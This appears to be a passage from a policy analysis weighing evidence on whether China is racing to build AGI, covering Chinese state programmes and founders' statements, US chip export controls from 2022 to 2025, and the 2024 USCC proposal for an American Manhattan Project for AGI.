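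The Skeptic also pointed to regulation. Baidu showed its chatbot in March 2023, then waited months for regulators to finish their rules and license it for the public. One might expect a government to hurry if it thought the first country to reach AGI would dominate the rest. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang had also said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition" in AI. The Believer dismissed Ding's statement as diplomacy and cited Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi on AI. In February 2025, Gao had called AI the "strategic commanding height in great power competition" and said the world was moving from weak to strong AI. Gao's article shows that an influential scientist was making the argument in the party's own newspaper, but not that the leadership had adopted it.

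### The local programmes

The sceptics' case is weaker for programmes below the national level. Loke and Ó hÉigeartaigh do not discuss them, and ChinaTalk's Skeptic dismisses them, saying that their details are about health care, city management and self-driving cars.

That is right for some programmes. Inner Mongolia held a "general artificial intelligence" competition for more than 120 companies in December 2023, and Anhui province soon held another, with more than 300 project teams. Both contests were for applications, so the organisers probably meant the phrase in its broad sense. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, a 2026 essay on Chinese industrial policy, explains why such labels spread. Local officials win promotion by showing visible results in fields that Beijing has marked as strategic, and provinces compete to attract companies. Once the Politburo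 had used the phrase, provincial governments had good reason to apply it to their existing AI work.

Other programmes are stronger evidence of official interest in AGI. In May 2023 the Beijing city government issued measures to explore new paths towards AGI through embodied and brain-inspired systems, pool computing power and build tests for general intelligence. Alongside this research agenda, the measures cover finance and medicine. In April 2025 Shanghai issued its own programme, which includes robotics, scientific AI and brain-inspired AI.

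The clearest case is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), founded in 2020 with support from the city and the Ministry of Science and Technology. Its director, the computer-vision researcher Zhu Songchun, had returned that year from the University of California, Los Angeles. The institute's task is to build agents with the core mental abilities of humans, which is close to AGI in the ordinary English sense. The World Robot Conference's profile *迈向通用人工智能* ("Towards general artificial intelligence", 2026) lists what followed. In 2021 Zhu set up experimental classes in the subject at Peking and Tsinghua universities. In 2023 the institute and Peking University created a national key laboratory under his direction, and the Ministry of Education backed a training scheme he had started. In 2024 his team presented Tongtong, a simulated little girl that the profile calls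 the world's first general intelligent agent, and the city government included her in its annual work report.

Parts of the Chinese state have funded AGI research for years, so it is wrong to say that Beijing has no interest in the subject. But a key laboratory and a training scheme are ordinary ways for China to support a field of science, and they do not show that it has decided to concentrate national resources on reaching AGI first.

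Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) avoids choosing between AGI and adoption by describing Chinese developers as competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products. It attributes this partly to official policy and partly to their having fewer chips and less money than American firms. This account fits the national texts well but is less convincing about what the companies want. A laboratory with few chips would have to be efficient whatever it was trying to build, so competing on efficiency does not rule out pursuing AGI. Brookings names only DeepSeek's founder and Alibaba's chief executive as examples of Chinese AI leaders who talk about AGI as a turning point, but several others have said that it is their goal.

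American Affairs is more cautious about the government, saying that Beijing has not settled on one approach to AI and is supporting several. It also gives new reasons to think that some officials take superintelligence seriously, but says that the view of AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, is perhaps the most influential in China.

### What the founders say

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has been the most consistent about pursuing AGI. ChinaTalk quotes him as saying, "Our destination is AGI." He described the company's research aims at length in a July 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot AI, has called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (now also known as Z.ai), has said his company does research on superintelligence and aims to lead the world.

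Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, announced in February 2025 that AGI was the company's ultimate goal. He meant a system with more than 80 per cent of human capabilities. He justified the goal on commercial grounds, saying that wages make up about half of the world's output, so whoever could automate the work would create the world's largest industry. By September he was calling AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the final aim.

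Others in the industry disagree. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, has said that today's best AI is far from AGI and that nobody yet knows how to reach it. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, contrasts American interest in AGI with China's concern for practical problems. Kai-Fu Lee, whose company 01.AI has pulled back from developing its own foundation models, wrote in 2018 that AGI was decades or centuries away, if it was possible at all.

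Founders have reason to exaggerate because talk of AGI attracts investors and staff. Zhipu made one of its most detailed public statements about AGI in an interview shortly before its IPO. Liang is the most useful case because of what he told investors in private.

In May 2026 Liang spent about four hours answering investors' questions during DeepSeek's first outside fundraising. What appeared to be a transcript spread online in July. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, wrote that Bloomberg had not verified it. They also reported that DeepSeek had suspended a second funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments, which suggests the transcript was at least partly genuine. His main message had already been reported on 22 May, when TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026)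 said he was telling investors he would put open-source AGI research before making money.

In the translated extracts in The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, Liang says that DeepSeek builds each model first of all to help its own researchers make the next one, which he considers the fastest route to AGI. This is an early form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, though he adds that people still have to work alongside the models. He says the main unsolved problem is continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning after its training, and that nobody has found a method that works.

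Liang said AGI would not arrive at a critical point, although progress might stop being linear once AI sped up research. He shares that second belief with American laboratories, but he rejects the idea of a finishing line that one side crosses first. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an August 2026 analysis of the minutes, he expected the United States to keep its lead in capability for now and did not sound like someone racing against time. The minutes contain no discussion of the dangers of AGI.

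Liang also told the investors that the government would not give him a single cent. ChinaTalk advises against taking this literally, since he was assuring investors that he would manage their money carefully. When the round closed in June, the backers included companies such as Tencent and a state vehicle, the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund. The state therefore owns part of a company that says it exists to build AGI. But Liang put up 40 per cent of the money, according to The Low Down, so this looks like a private project that the state chose to support. Nothing in the extracts suggests that officials set its research goals.

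### AGI through robots

Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, found that many Chinese scientists expect a different route to AGI than American laboratories do. The usual theory at the leading American companies is that AI will learn to write code and do AI research, then improve itself rapidly inside data centres. The Chinese scientists Qian cites think human-level intelligence has to be learned partly from the physical world.

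Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, has described how this might work. Engineers first build a "brain" that can handle language and images. They then add a world model, which predicts the results of an action, and connect the system to a body. If a robot reaches for a cup and unexpectedly knocks it over, the system uses the error to correct its world model before the robot tries again. Repeated across many robots and tasks, this loop would produce data that no collection of text contains.

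Several senior scientists hold some version of this view. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who began working on embodied AI in the 1980s, expects AI to learn first from conversation with people, then from acting in virtual environments and finally in the physical world. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also puts physical interaction last. According to Qian, Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University thinks AGI must not only process data but also sense its surroundings, act on them and adjust to both people and things. Zheng briefed the Politburo at its April 2025 session, which is the best evidence that a particular idea of AGI has reached the top leadership, though the readout does not show what Xi thought of it.

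Qian thinks the scarcity of chips helps to explain the theory's appeal, because China is behind if AGI depends on huge data centres but has an advantage if it depends on robots and factories. She adds that American laboratories, which have plenty of chips, favour a theory that suits them just as well. Either theory could still be right, but these motives make it risky to assume that a Chinese scientist and an American official mean the same thing by AGI. The Chinese government may have a different motive. Qian suggests that it probably supports embodied AI because of a shrinking workforce.

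She relies on statements by prominent people rather than a survey, and she acknowledges that there is no consensus. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, thinks embodied AI is crucial but expects large models to remain the foundation. ChinaTalk reports that Liang called world models "irrelevant" to reaching higher intelligence and expected self-improving AI to come first and then solve robotics.

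Her more important point for judging Chinese intentions is that companies can work towards AGI without using the word. In February 2026 MiniMax, which has a reputation for caring only about products, said that AI was generating 80 per cent of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, has built a system that feeds records of its own work back into training, and reported that the system had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither presented this as recursive self-improvement, and the institute described its work in terms of the state's AI+ targets. An analyst who searched Chinese documents for AGI would miss both but would find Anhui's competition for applications.

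### How expert opinion moved in 2026

At the end of 2025 the sceptical view was common among American specialists. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the White House, said in December that he was thankful China did not seem "AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything. Qian judged in 2026 that Beijing was "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", though she thought the sceptical view was becoming harder to defend. Thompson (2026) interviewed about a dozen experts for *How China Thinks About AI* and found that they had become less certain by September, after the leak from DeepSeek.

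Martin Chorzempa, of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, said that Chinese firms were more serious about AGI and recursive self-improvement than most people believed. He called himself an outlier, but cited the stated goals of DeepSeek and Moonshot and other companies' remarks to shareholders about self-improving AI. In March, he had written in the DigiChina collection that China's strategy could seem the opposite of America's, with Chinese companies as fast followers, but that the two governments' plans had striking similarities.

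Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks Xi sees AI as something that improves a huge number of industries. He said Americans fit every new result into a story about how close AGI is, but China's political leaders have not been drawn to that conclusion. Yet he also said that AI was now "far and away" the technology those leaders cared about most. In early 2025 ChinaTalk had described it as one priority among many.

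Chorzempa and Sheehan can both be right, because one was describing companies and the other the Politburo. Neither describes a state programme to reach AGI first, so their accounts don't support the strongest version of the race claim. They also make parts of the sceptics' case look dated. In early 2025 a specialist could reasonably say that DeepSeek was an exception and that no major national plan mentioned AGI. By late 2026 several leading companies had named AGI as their goal, a state fund had invested in one of them, and China's own news agency had translated a sentence in the five-year plan as a reference to AGI.

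ChinaTalk had warned that its conclusion might become outdated. It said the signs of change would be the government or major investors starting to centralise resources radically, and a different tone in their public statements. The tone has changed somewhat, more among companies than among officials. Finding out whether resources are also being centralised would take evidence about money, chips and people, which official texts can't provide.

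## American chip export controls from 2022 to January 2025

In October 2022, the Biden administration began requiring licences to sell the most powerful AI chips to China and said it would refuse most applications. This was six months before the Politburo first called for the development of 通用人工智能 (which can mean AGI or general-purpose AI). The administration tightened the rules in October 2023 and December 2024, and in January 2025 it tried to extend them to most of the world. Officials said they were holding back China's military. Critics think they were also acting on a mistaken belief that China was racing the United States to AGI, but the officials' statements give that criticism only limited support.

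### What the rules restricted

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covered a chip if it met two conditions. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, which matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. It also had to score at least 4,800 when its speed, in trillions of operations a second, was multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, then widely used to train AI, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 4,992, just above the threshold.

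The rule applied to chips that foreign factories made with American technology, which was essential because Taiwan makes most advanced chips. It also restricted parts for Chinese supercomputers, equipment for making advanced chips, and the help Americans could give China's most advanced chip factories.

The rule applied only to chips that met both criteria, so Nvidia could avoid it by selling chips that met only one. It cut the data rate to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

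The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap by dropping the data-rate test. It kept the score and added a test of density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without the density test, a Chinese buyer could have combined many small chips to match a few large ones. A chip meant for data centres is subject to the strictest row that fits it.

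| Score | Density | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | BIS normally refuses a licence |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | BIS normally refuses a licence |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Seller notifies BIS, which can object |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | Seller notifies BIS, which can object |

A chip that scores 2,000 and measures 400 square millimetres has a density of 5, so its maker has to notify BIS. At 300 square millimetres, the same performance gives a density of 6.7, and BIS will normally refuse the sale. Most chips for home computers stayed exempt. The rule also covered Chinese companies' operations abroad and dozens of other countries through which chips might reach China. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has less processing power but plenty of fast memory and is better suited to running models than to training them.

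In December 2024 BIS restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips fast enough to keep them from sitting idle. It also restricted more chipmaking equipment and added 140 organisations to the Entity List of foreign buyers that need a licence for American goods.

The last and broadest measure was the AI Diffusion Rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It divided the world into three tiers:

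- The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, could buy chips freely.
- About 120 other countries faced caps on the computing power they could import, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025). Data centres that BIS had approved in advance could buy more easily.
- China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could expect a refusal.

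The rule also restricted, for the first time, exports of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. This restriction applied to models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train and whose developers had kept the weights private.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, but on 13 May the Trump administration told its officials not to enforce it, so no exporter had to obey the caps. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) notes that BIS promised a formal notice and a replacement.

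### The reasons in the rule texts

In the 2022 rule, BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and watch its citizens. BIS came closest to the race claim when it wrote, in half a sentence, that China had announced its intent to lead the world in AI by 2030. This fairly summarized the State Council's 2017 plan, which did not name AGI as a goal. BIS used the statement to support a point about the military.

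In the 2023 rule, BIS argued that frontier models could improve weapons design and operational planning, and that China would use them to pursue its goal of surpassing American military power. As evidence of that goal, BIS cited the US intelligence agencies' threat assessment of February 2023. This is a belief about China's military intentions, and China could have this goal without having any view about AGI.

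In the Diffusion Rule, BIS put more weight on what advanced AI models might do. It warned that they could help people without expert training make chemical or biological weapons, and could support powerful cyberattacks. It also cited a 2018 law that says national security requires the United States to keep its lead in technology. American AI laboratories describe the dangers of these models in much the same way, so the rule's drafters were probably familiar with their thinking. But BIS's opening argument for the rule did not rely on any claim about Beijing's plans for AGI.

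American officials were trying to limit Chinese military computing years before the 2022 chip rules, and well before AGI became a common subject in Washington. In 2015 BIS put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List because it believed the university's supercomputers were being used to develop nuclear weapons. It added more supercomputing organisations in 2019 and 2021. The 2022 rule tightened the restrictions on 28 organisations already on the list.

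In 2022, BIS stopped relying on a list of named buyers and restricted chip sales to China as a whole. It cited military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of putting civilian technology to military use, which makes it hard to know where a chip will end up. This explanation is reasonable, but a countrywide ban also holds back Chinese companies, and officials were more open about wanting this when they spoke in public.

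### What officials said outside the rules

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave the best-known statement of the policy three weeks before the first rule. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said that the United States had previously been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain key technologies, but that now "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". In *U.S. Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022), the law firm Covington & Burling described the October rules as the approach Sullivan had previewed.

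Sullivan's sentence was about foundational technologies "such as advanced logic and memory chips", though people often quote it as if it were about AI. AI appeared in the speech mainly as one item in a list with quantum computing and microelectronics, and he did not mention AGI. He described a competitor that was determined to overtake American technology and would spend "nearly limitless resources" on doing so. China's published plans supported his belief about its aim, but his description of its spending was rhetoric.

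Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said in December 2023 that the United States was a couple of years ahead of China and added, "No way are we going to let them catch up." The Republic of Agora (2025) quotes this remark as a clear outline of the strategy. Raimondo's department wrote the rules, and the aim she described was wider than keeping chips out of weapons laboratories.

Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, explained why such a lead might matter in *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025), a podcast interview recorded after he left office. He said the race to the frontier was largely a race to some version of AGI. But he compared AI to electricity and the internet, and expected the leader to gain a stronger economy, better weapons and more influence abroad. When his host said there would be no moment when the clock ran out and one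 side won, Kahl called it a great summary, which suggests he did not expect the leader to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

Ben Buchanan, who had been Biden's special adviser on AI, came closer to citing AGI as a reason for the controls. In a March 2025 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, he said that AGI would bring profound economic, military and intelligence capabilities, and that American leadership in AI was fundamental to national security. This is still a belief about the value of AGI, and anyone who holds it will want China to get AGI later rather than sooner, whether or not China's leaders have thought about AGI.

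The Wire China goes further, saying that the goal of an AGI lead over China reportedly helped motivate the Biden administration. That may well be right, given what Buchanan said, but a report of a motive is weaker evidence than an official's own account. The public record shows that officials wanted a lasting lead in technology and thought powerful AI would strengthen whoever had it, but it doesn't show that they relied on the race claim.

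The change of government in 2025 offers a rough test of whether the controls depended on beliefs about AGI. The Wire China describes the Trump administration as more sceptical about AGI. The administration kept the ban on selling China the best chips, and in April 2025 it extended the licence requirement to the H20, though it reversed that decision in the summer. The core of the policy therefore survived under officials who cared less about AGI. They did drop the Diffusion Rule and its global caps, but American chip companies and many foreign governments had their own reasons for disliking those caps.

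### The case that Washington misread China

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* gives a different history of the policy, in which the controls grew out of two ideas. The first was compute governance, the proposal that governments could manage AI's dangers by controlling access to the chips it needs. AI safety researchers developed this idea with all kinds of misuse in mind, including by terrorists. The second was that the United States should exploit choke points, the places in a supply chain where a few companies make something that everyone needs.

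In 2021 and 2022, according to the essay, people in this field came to see China as the main danger, because an authoritarian state that reached AGI first might use it to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Former staff of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, then took jobs in the White House and the Commerce Department. They drove the work on export controls and heavily influenced Sullivan, according to the essay.

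The essay argues that this picture of China was wrong. It says the companies building China's best models are civilian, have little or no connection to the army, and are working on civilian products. American officials misunderstood military-civil fusion and gave almost no weight to what AI could do for medicine or clean energy in China. The policy cost chip companies and their suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, led China to restrict exports of critical minerals, and made it harder to agree on safety rules. Like *The Manhattan Trap*, the essay warns that a government that expects to be dominated might attack first. It adds that Beijing might move against Taiwan, where American companies have their chips made.

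The history plausibly explains why officials chose to control computing power and why they set the thresholds around the training of large models. It offers weaker evidence of what those officials believed about Beijing, because it infers their beliefs from their careers and funding and quotes none of them on China's plans for AGI. The essay's writer has also published with Graylin, so the two are not independent critics.

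Two facts also weaken the point about civilian companies. The organisations that the 2022 rule singled out included national supercomputing centres and universities that do defence research, as well as commercial AI companies. Several leading Chinese developers also let anyone download their models, so the army can use those models without any connection to the developers.

The essay's best point is against the Diffusion Rule, which BIS wanted to use to stop China from using chips in other countries' data centres, partly for military reasons. The essay argues that no army would send sensitive data to a foreign cloud company. That is probably true of intelligence files, but a front company could train a general model abroad on ordinary data and bring it home. BIS had already cited reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. The Congressional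 Research Service's *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence* also noted that the earlier controls did not prohibit Chinese firms from training models on cloud services. The gap in the controls was real, though the evidence for it concerned companies more than the army.

### The argument that does not depend on AGI

Supporters of the controls can accept everything the sceptics say about Beijing and AGI, because China would still be the country the United States is most likely to fight in a major war, probably over Taiwan. Kahl describes how AI already helps armed forces find targets in masses of satellite images and intercepted signals. In Ukraine it guides drones to their targets after jamming has cut off the pilot. If more computing power would help the Chinese army do such things better, the United States has a reason to limit China's access to it, whatever China's leaders think about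 superintelligence.

The Chinese military's interest in American technology is well documented. In 2025 the American chip-design software company Cadence pleaded guilty over sales to the National University of Defense Technology, which BIS had listed in 2015. The sales took place between 2015 and 2021, and Cadence paid about $213 million in penalties.

In the payoff tables, this argument makes controls the better choice at any value of p, the chance that China is racing. But that follows only if the controls deprive China's army of something it needs and the benefit outweighs the lost sales, retaliation and Chinese substitutes. A drone's guidance chip falls far below the thresholds, so the controls matter mainly for training models and for processing intelligence on a large scale. A government short of chips can also give its army first claim on them.

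BIS said in 2023 that it had been assessing how well its controls worked. It described loopholes, such as chips that trained AI nearly as well as the banned ones, but did not estimate the controls' effect on Chinese forces. The military argument is a sound reason for some controls, but without such an estimate it doesn't show that these controls had the right scope. It also gives little support for keeping the largest possible lead over Chinese civilian companies.

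### Did the controls create what they feared?

The Cairo Review calls the arms race to AGI a self-fulfilling prophecy. It reports that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, now more or less admits that the export controls sped up Chinese technology. This could mean that the controls pushed China to make its own chips, or that they pushed its government to pursue AGI.

China's leaders wanted their own chip industry years before the United States began its campaign of tighter chip controls in 2018, so those controls cannot have created the ambition. In 2014 the Chinese government adopted a policy of leading the world in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030, and set up a national fund to invest in chip companies. In 2015 it published Made in China 2025, an industrial plan to replace foreign suppliers in chips and other advanced industries.

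The export controls could still have helped China achieve self-reliance in chipmaking. American exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service, so Chinese factories relied on American machines as they pursued this goal. Whatever Beijing said, factory managers had little reason to buy Chinese machines while better American ones were available. By 2024 the exports had fallen to $4.2 billion, not counting sales through other countries. Factories that cannot buy American equipment become customers for Chinese toolmakers, and AI companies that cannot buy from Nvidia have a reason to help Huawei improve its chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that the restrictions had cut his company's share of the Chinese market nearly in half, though he was arguing for permission to sell more.

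Some of this switching would have happened anyway, because China often pushes out foreign suppliers once domestic ones are good enough. The controls probably made it happen sooner. They also denied Chinese chipmakers some of the machines they needed to succeed, so greater effort did not necessarily mean faster progress. Beijing's policy came before the controls, but one cannot tell from the dates how much the controls added to it.

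The evidence that the controls pushed China's government towards AGI is much weaker. The Politburo's phrase of April 2023 came six months after the first rule, but also five months after the release of ChatGPT, which is at least as likely a cause. The national plans that followed focused mostly on adopting AI. If Qian is right that a shortage of chips made robots more attractive to Chinese scientists as a path to AGI, the controls may even have steered some of them away from the giant data centres that Americans associate with the AGI race.

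### What the controls did to Chinese AI

RAND's May 2025 commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* argued that the controls had substantially slowed China's progress in AI and chips. It also predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year. Both can be true because a single model uses only a small part of a country's computing power.

If American companies have 100 units of compute, Chinese companies have 10, and training a frontier model takes 2, both countries can train one. The Americans then have 98 units left for experiments, other models and paying customers, and the Chinese have 8. RAND put the actual American advantage in 2025 at roughly ten to one. It compares China to a manufacturer with few production lines, which can still make one excellent product but can't make it cheaply or in large numbers, or try out many new products. On this account,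 a leading Chinese model is poor evidence that the controls have failed.

The controls also had large gaps. The H800, which Nvidia had designed to stay under the first thresholds, helped make DeepSeek's rise possible. Some Chinese chipmakers on the Entity List built physical bridges to neighbouring buildings that were not on it, where they could use advanced equipment. In the worst failure, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, produced about 3 million chip dies (the pieces of silicon that hold a processor's circuits) for a company secretly acting for Huawei. RAND estimates that these dies gave China as much computing power as a million Nvidia H100s. By comparison, known smuggling operations usually involved tens of thousands of chips.

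Advance warning also weakened the controls. BIS explained in 2023 that it had given little notice of the first rule because a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. But news of the 2024 limits on high-bandwidth memory leaked in July, and BIS did not publish them until December. By then, Chinese firms had bought enough memory to last for the next few years.

RAND does not estimate how much compute China would have had without the controls, and American companies would still have had more because they spend much more on it. Its claim of a substantial slowdown is therefore a judgment, but it is a reasonable one because Chinese companies smuggled the banned chips and set up front companies to get them. Companies with good alternatives would be unlikely to do that.

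Whether the policy worked depends on which of its aims is being judged. Kahl said in November 2025 that China was still years behind in chips but only about six months behind in models. A year or two earlier, he would have put the gap in models at one or two years. By Raimondo's standard, the controls were doing well on hardware but losing ground on models.

RAND's account is a problem for anyone who supports the controls because of the race claim. If China's government did concentrate its resources on reaching AGI first, that project would get chips before other users in the country, and the shortage would fall on them. The controls could hold back such a project if training runs keep growing. RAND calculates that matching a cluster of 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's best, with higher energy use and much harder engineering. For now, the controls do less to stop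 China from building a leading model than to limit how many people and companies can use one, and widespread use is the goal of the AI+ initiative.

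## The proposal for an American Manhattan Project for AGI

On 19 November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) proposed that the United States speed up its own work on AGI, in addition to the chip controls meant to slow China down. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The same day, commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The report contains no direct evidence of this, and the commissioner who had suggested the programme later defended it with an argument that does not depend on China racing.

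### What the commission asked for

The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains, and said they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second condition is much more demanding and comes close to describing superintelligence.

The commission asked Congress for two measures. One was authority for the executive branch to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, along with the money to pay them. Congress usually approves spending a year at a time, which makes it risky for a company to build a data centre for a government customer. The other was a "DX" rating for the project, the top priority in the system the Pentagon uses to get urgent orders filled. A manufacturer with a DX-rated order for a data centre's transformers has to fill it before ordinary orders from factories or hospitals. The rating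 provides no funding, and the commission did not say how much the programme should cost.

Congress created the commission in 2000 to report on how trade and economic ties with China affect national security. It can hold hearings and make recommendations, but it cannot pass laws or give orders to the Pentagon, and Congress can ignore its advice. All 12 commissioners voted for the 2024 report, and they put the AGI programme among the ten most important of its 32 recommendations. Because they voted on the report as a whole, the unanimous vote does not show that all 12 thought China was racing to build AGI.

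### The evidence in the report

The commission set out its case on AI in a chapter of the report, the USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). The passage closest to the race claim is a single paragraph about the two countries competing for "AI supremacy". It makes five points:

- Chinese commentators saw a "Sputnik moment" in May 2017, when Google's AlphaGo program beat China's best player of the board game Go. The source is a 2019 piece by Kai-Fu Lee, himself a sceptic about AGI, who was describing how Chinese entrepreneurs and officials became excited about AI.
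- Two months after the match, the State Council published its 2017 AI plan, which did not name AGI as a goal.
- ChatGPT surprised China's AI industry in late 2022. The source is a *New York Times* article called "Why China Didn't Invent ChatGPT". If the industry was caught off guard, a national push for AGI was probably not under way by then, though one could have started later.
- In March 2024 Premier Li Qiang announced the AI+ initiative, which he described as a way to modernise traditional industries. This is evidence of a policy of adoption.
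- Beijing was making "noteworthy investments" in AI for economic growth and to overtake the American military. The sources include a study of military AI and testimony by Ngor Luong, then an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The testimony, as published by CSET, concerned investment trends and the commercial development of AI.

Other parts of the chapter contain better evidence that the state was concentrating resources. The commission cited an estimate that state-led investment in chips had passed $150 billion since 2014, and a new national chip fund had raised another $47.5 billion. Government departments wanted to increase the country's computing power by about half between 2023 and 2025. The government had put about $6.2 billion into a project to build data centres in western China, and companies and other investors had added more than $28.4 billion.

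A state racing to AGI would need chips and data centres on this scale, but so would a state that wanted to stop depending on foreign chips and run more of its economy on AI. The commission itself gave those last two reasons. It presented the western data centres partly as a way to use cheap land and energy and help poorer regions. It also recalled Project 596, the national programme that produced China's first atomic bomb in 1964. That programme shows that Beijing can organise its own Manhattan Project, but the commission did not identify one for AGI.

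The military evidence was about narrower uses of AI. Of almost 2,000 Chinese military contracts awarded between April and November 2020, 119 appeared to involve AI directly, mostly for self-driving vehicles, surveillance and maintenance. The commission warned that this sample was old and included only unclassified purchases. The contracts give the United States a reason to worry about Chinese drones, but they are little evidence about China's plans for AGI.

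Some of the chapter's evidence suggests that China was not racing. Regulators required Chinese companies to test their chatbots with between 20,000 and 70,000 questions, and to submit another 5,000 to 10,000 that the chatbots would refuse to answer, about half of them on political subjects. These rules show that the government was willing to accept some delay, though a government in a hurry could still insist on political control. The commission also cited a study that found China struggling to spread AI through its universities and industries. Chinese executives and engineers put their own companies one or two years behind American ones, but a country that is behind could still be racing.

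The commission may have had secret evidence of a Chinese AGI programme. It received classified briefings in 2024 and can put material from them in a classified annex. The examples of briefing topics in its letter to Congress include Hong Kong, Taiwan and Chinese overhead surveillance, but not AI. The commissioners who spoke to reporters gave no hint of such evidence.

### How the commissioners explained it

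Tong's Reuters story about the report, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, quoted Helberg as saying, "China is racing towards AGI … It's critical that we take them extremely seriously." He also said that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. Helberg was a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the US government and could gain from a large federal AI programme. That is a reason to ask for his evidence, which the story did not give.

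Michael Kuiken, another commissioner, said in early 2025 that he had put the idea to his colleagues. He told Axios that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and that the United States had to get there first. He had advised the other commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any moment. He did not want to wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that China was further ahead than anyone had thought.

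This is an argument for acting without knowing what China is doing. It can be a good one when waiting is dangerous and acting has few downsides. But the same argument would have supported a crash programme in response to the Fifth Generation project or the missile gap. No finding about the rival could count against it, because evidence of a Chinese AGI programme would be a reason to hurry, and a lack of evidence might mean that the intelligence agencies had missed something.

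Kuiken also said little about the consequences of being wrong. When Axios asked about the danger of people losing control of AGI, he agreed that there were risks but said he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese government. His reply addressed who should own a controllable AGI, but American ownership would be much less reassuring if a hurried programme made AGI harder to control.

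### Lovely's criticism and Gwern's reply

On the day the report came out, the journalist Garrison Lovely called the evidence "threadbare" in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published in Obsolete. He found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the report's 793 pages, all of them in the sections that recommended racing to build it. He argued that a commission with solid evidence for Helberg's statement would surely have included it, though he did not claim to know that China was not racing.

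The chapter on technology supports him, because it mentions AGI only in the recommendation, despite a long discussion of Chinese models, chips and data. Some of his other points are weaker. He noted that the 2017 plan's target for the size of China's AI industry was close to what market analysts already forecast, and far too small for a country expecting AGI. But a target set in 2017 is poor evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted in 2024.

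Lovely also listed technical mistakes. The commission referred to a product called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and described OpenAI, a company, as "a closed model". These mistakes suggest that nobody with much knowledge of AI had checked the draft, but they don't show that the commission was wrong about China. Lovely himself wrongly wrote that the report has 344 endnotes, when the technology chapter alone has more than 620.

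In a comment that Lovely later added to the article, the pseudonymous writer Gwern mostly agreed with him and cited people who had been to China. One was the physicist Steve Hsu, whom Gwern described as a long-time China hawk and who had recently talked to investors, officials and researchers there. By Gwern's account, Hsu found no interest in an AI arms race. People were confident that China could let the Americans take the risks, catch up within a few years and then profit by producing AI more cheaply. Nobody would spend a billion dollars on a single training run without clear support from the country's top leaders, who were more concerned with chips, Taiwan and the ageing population.

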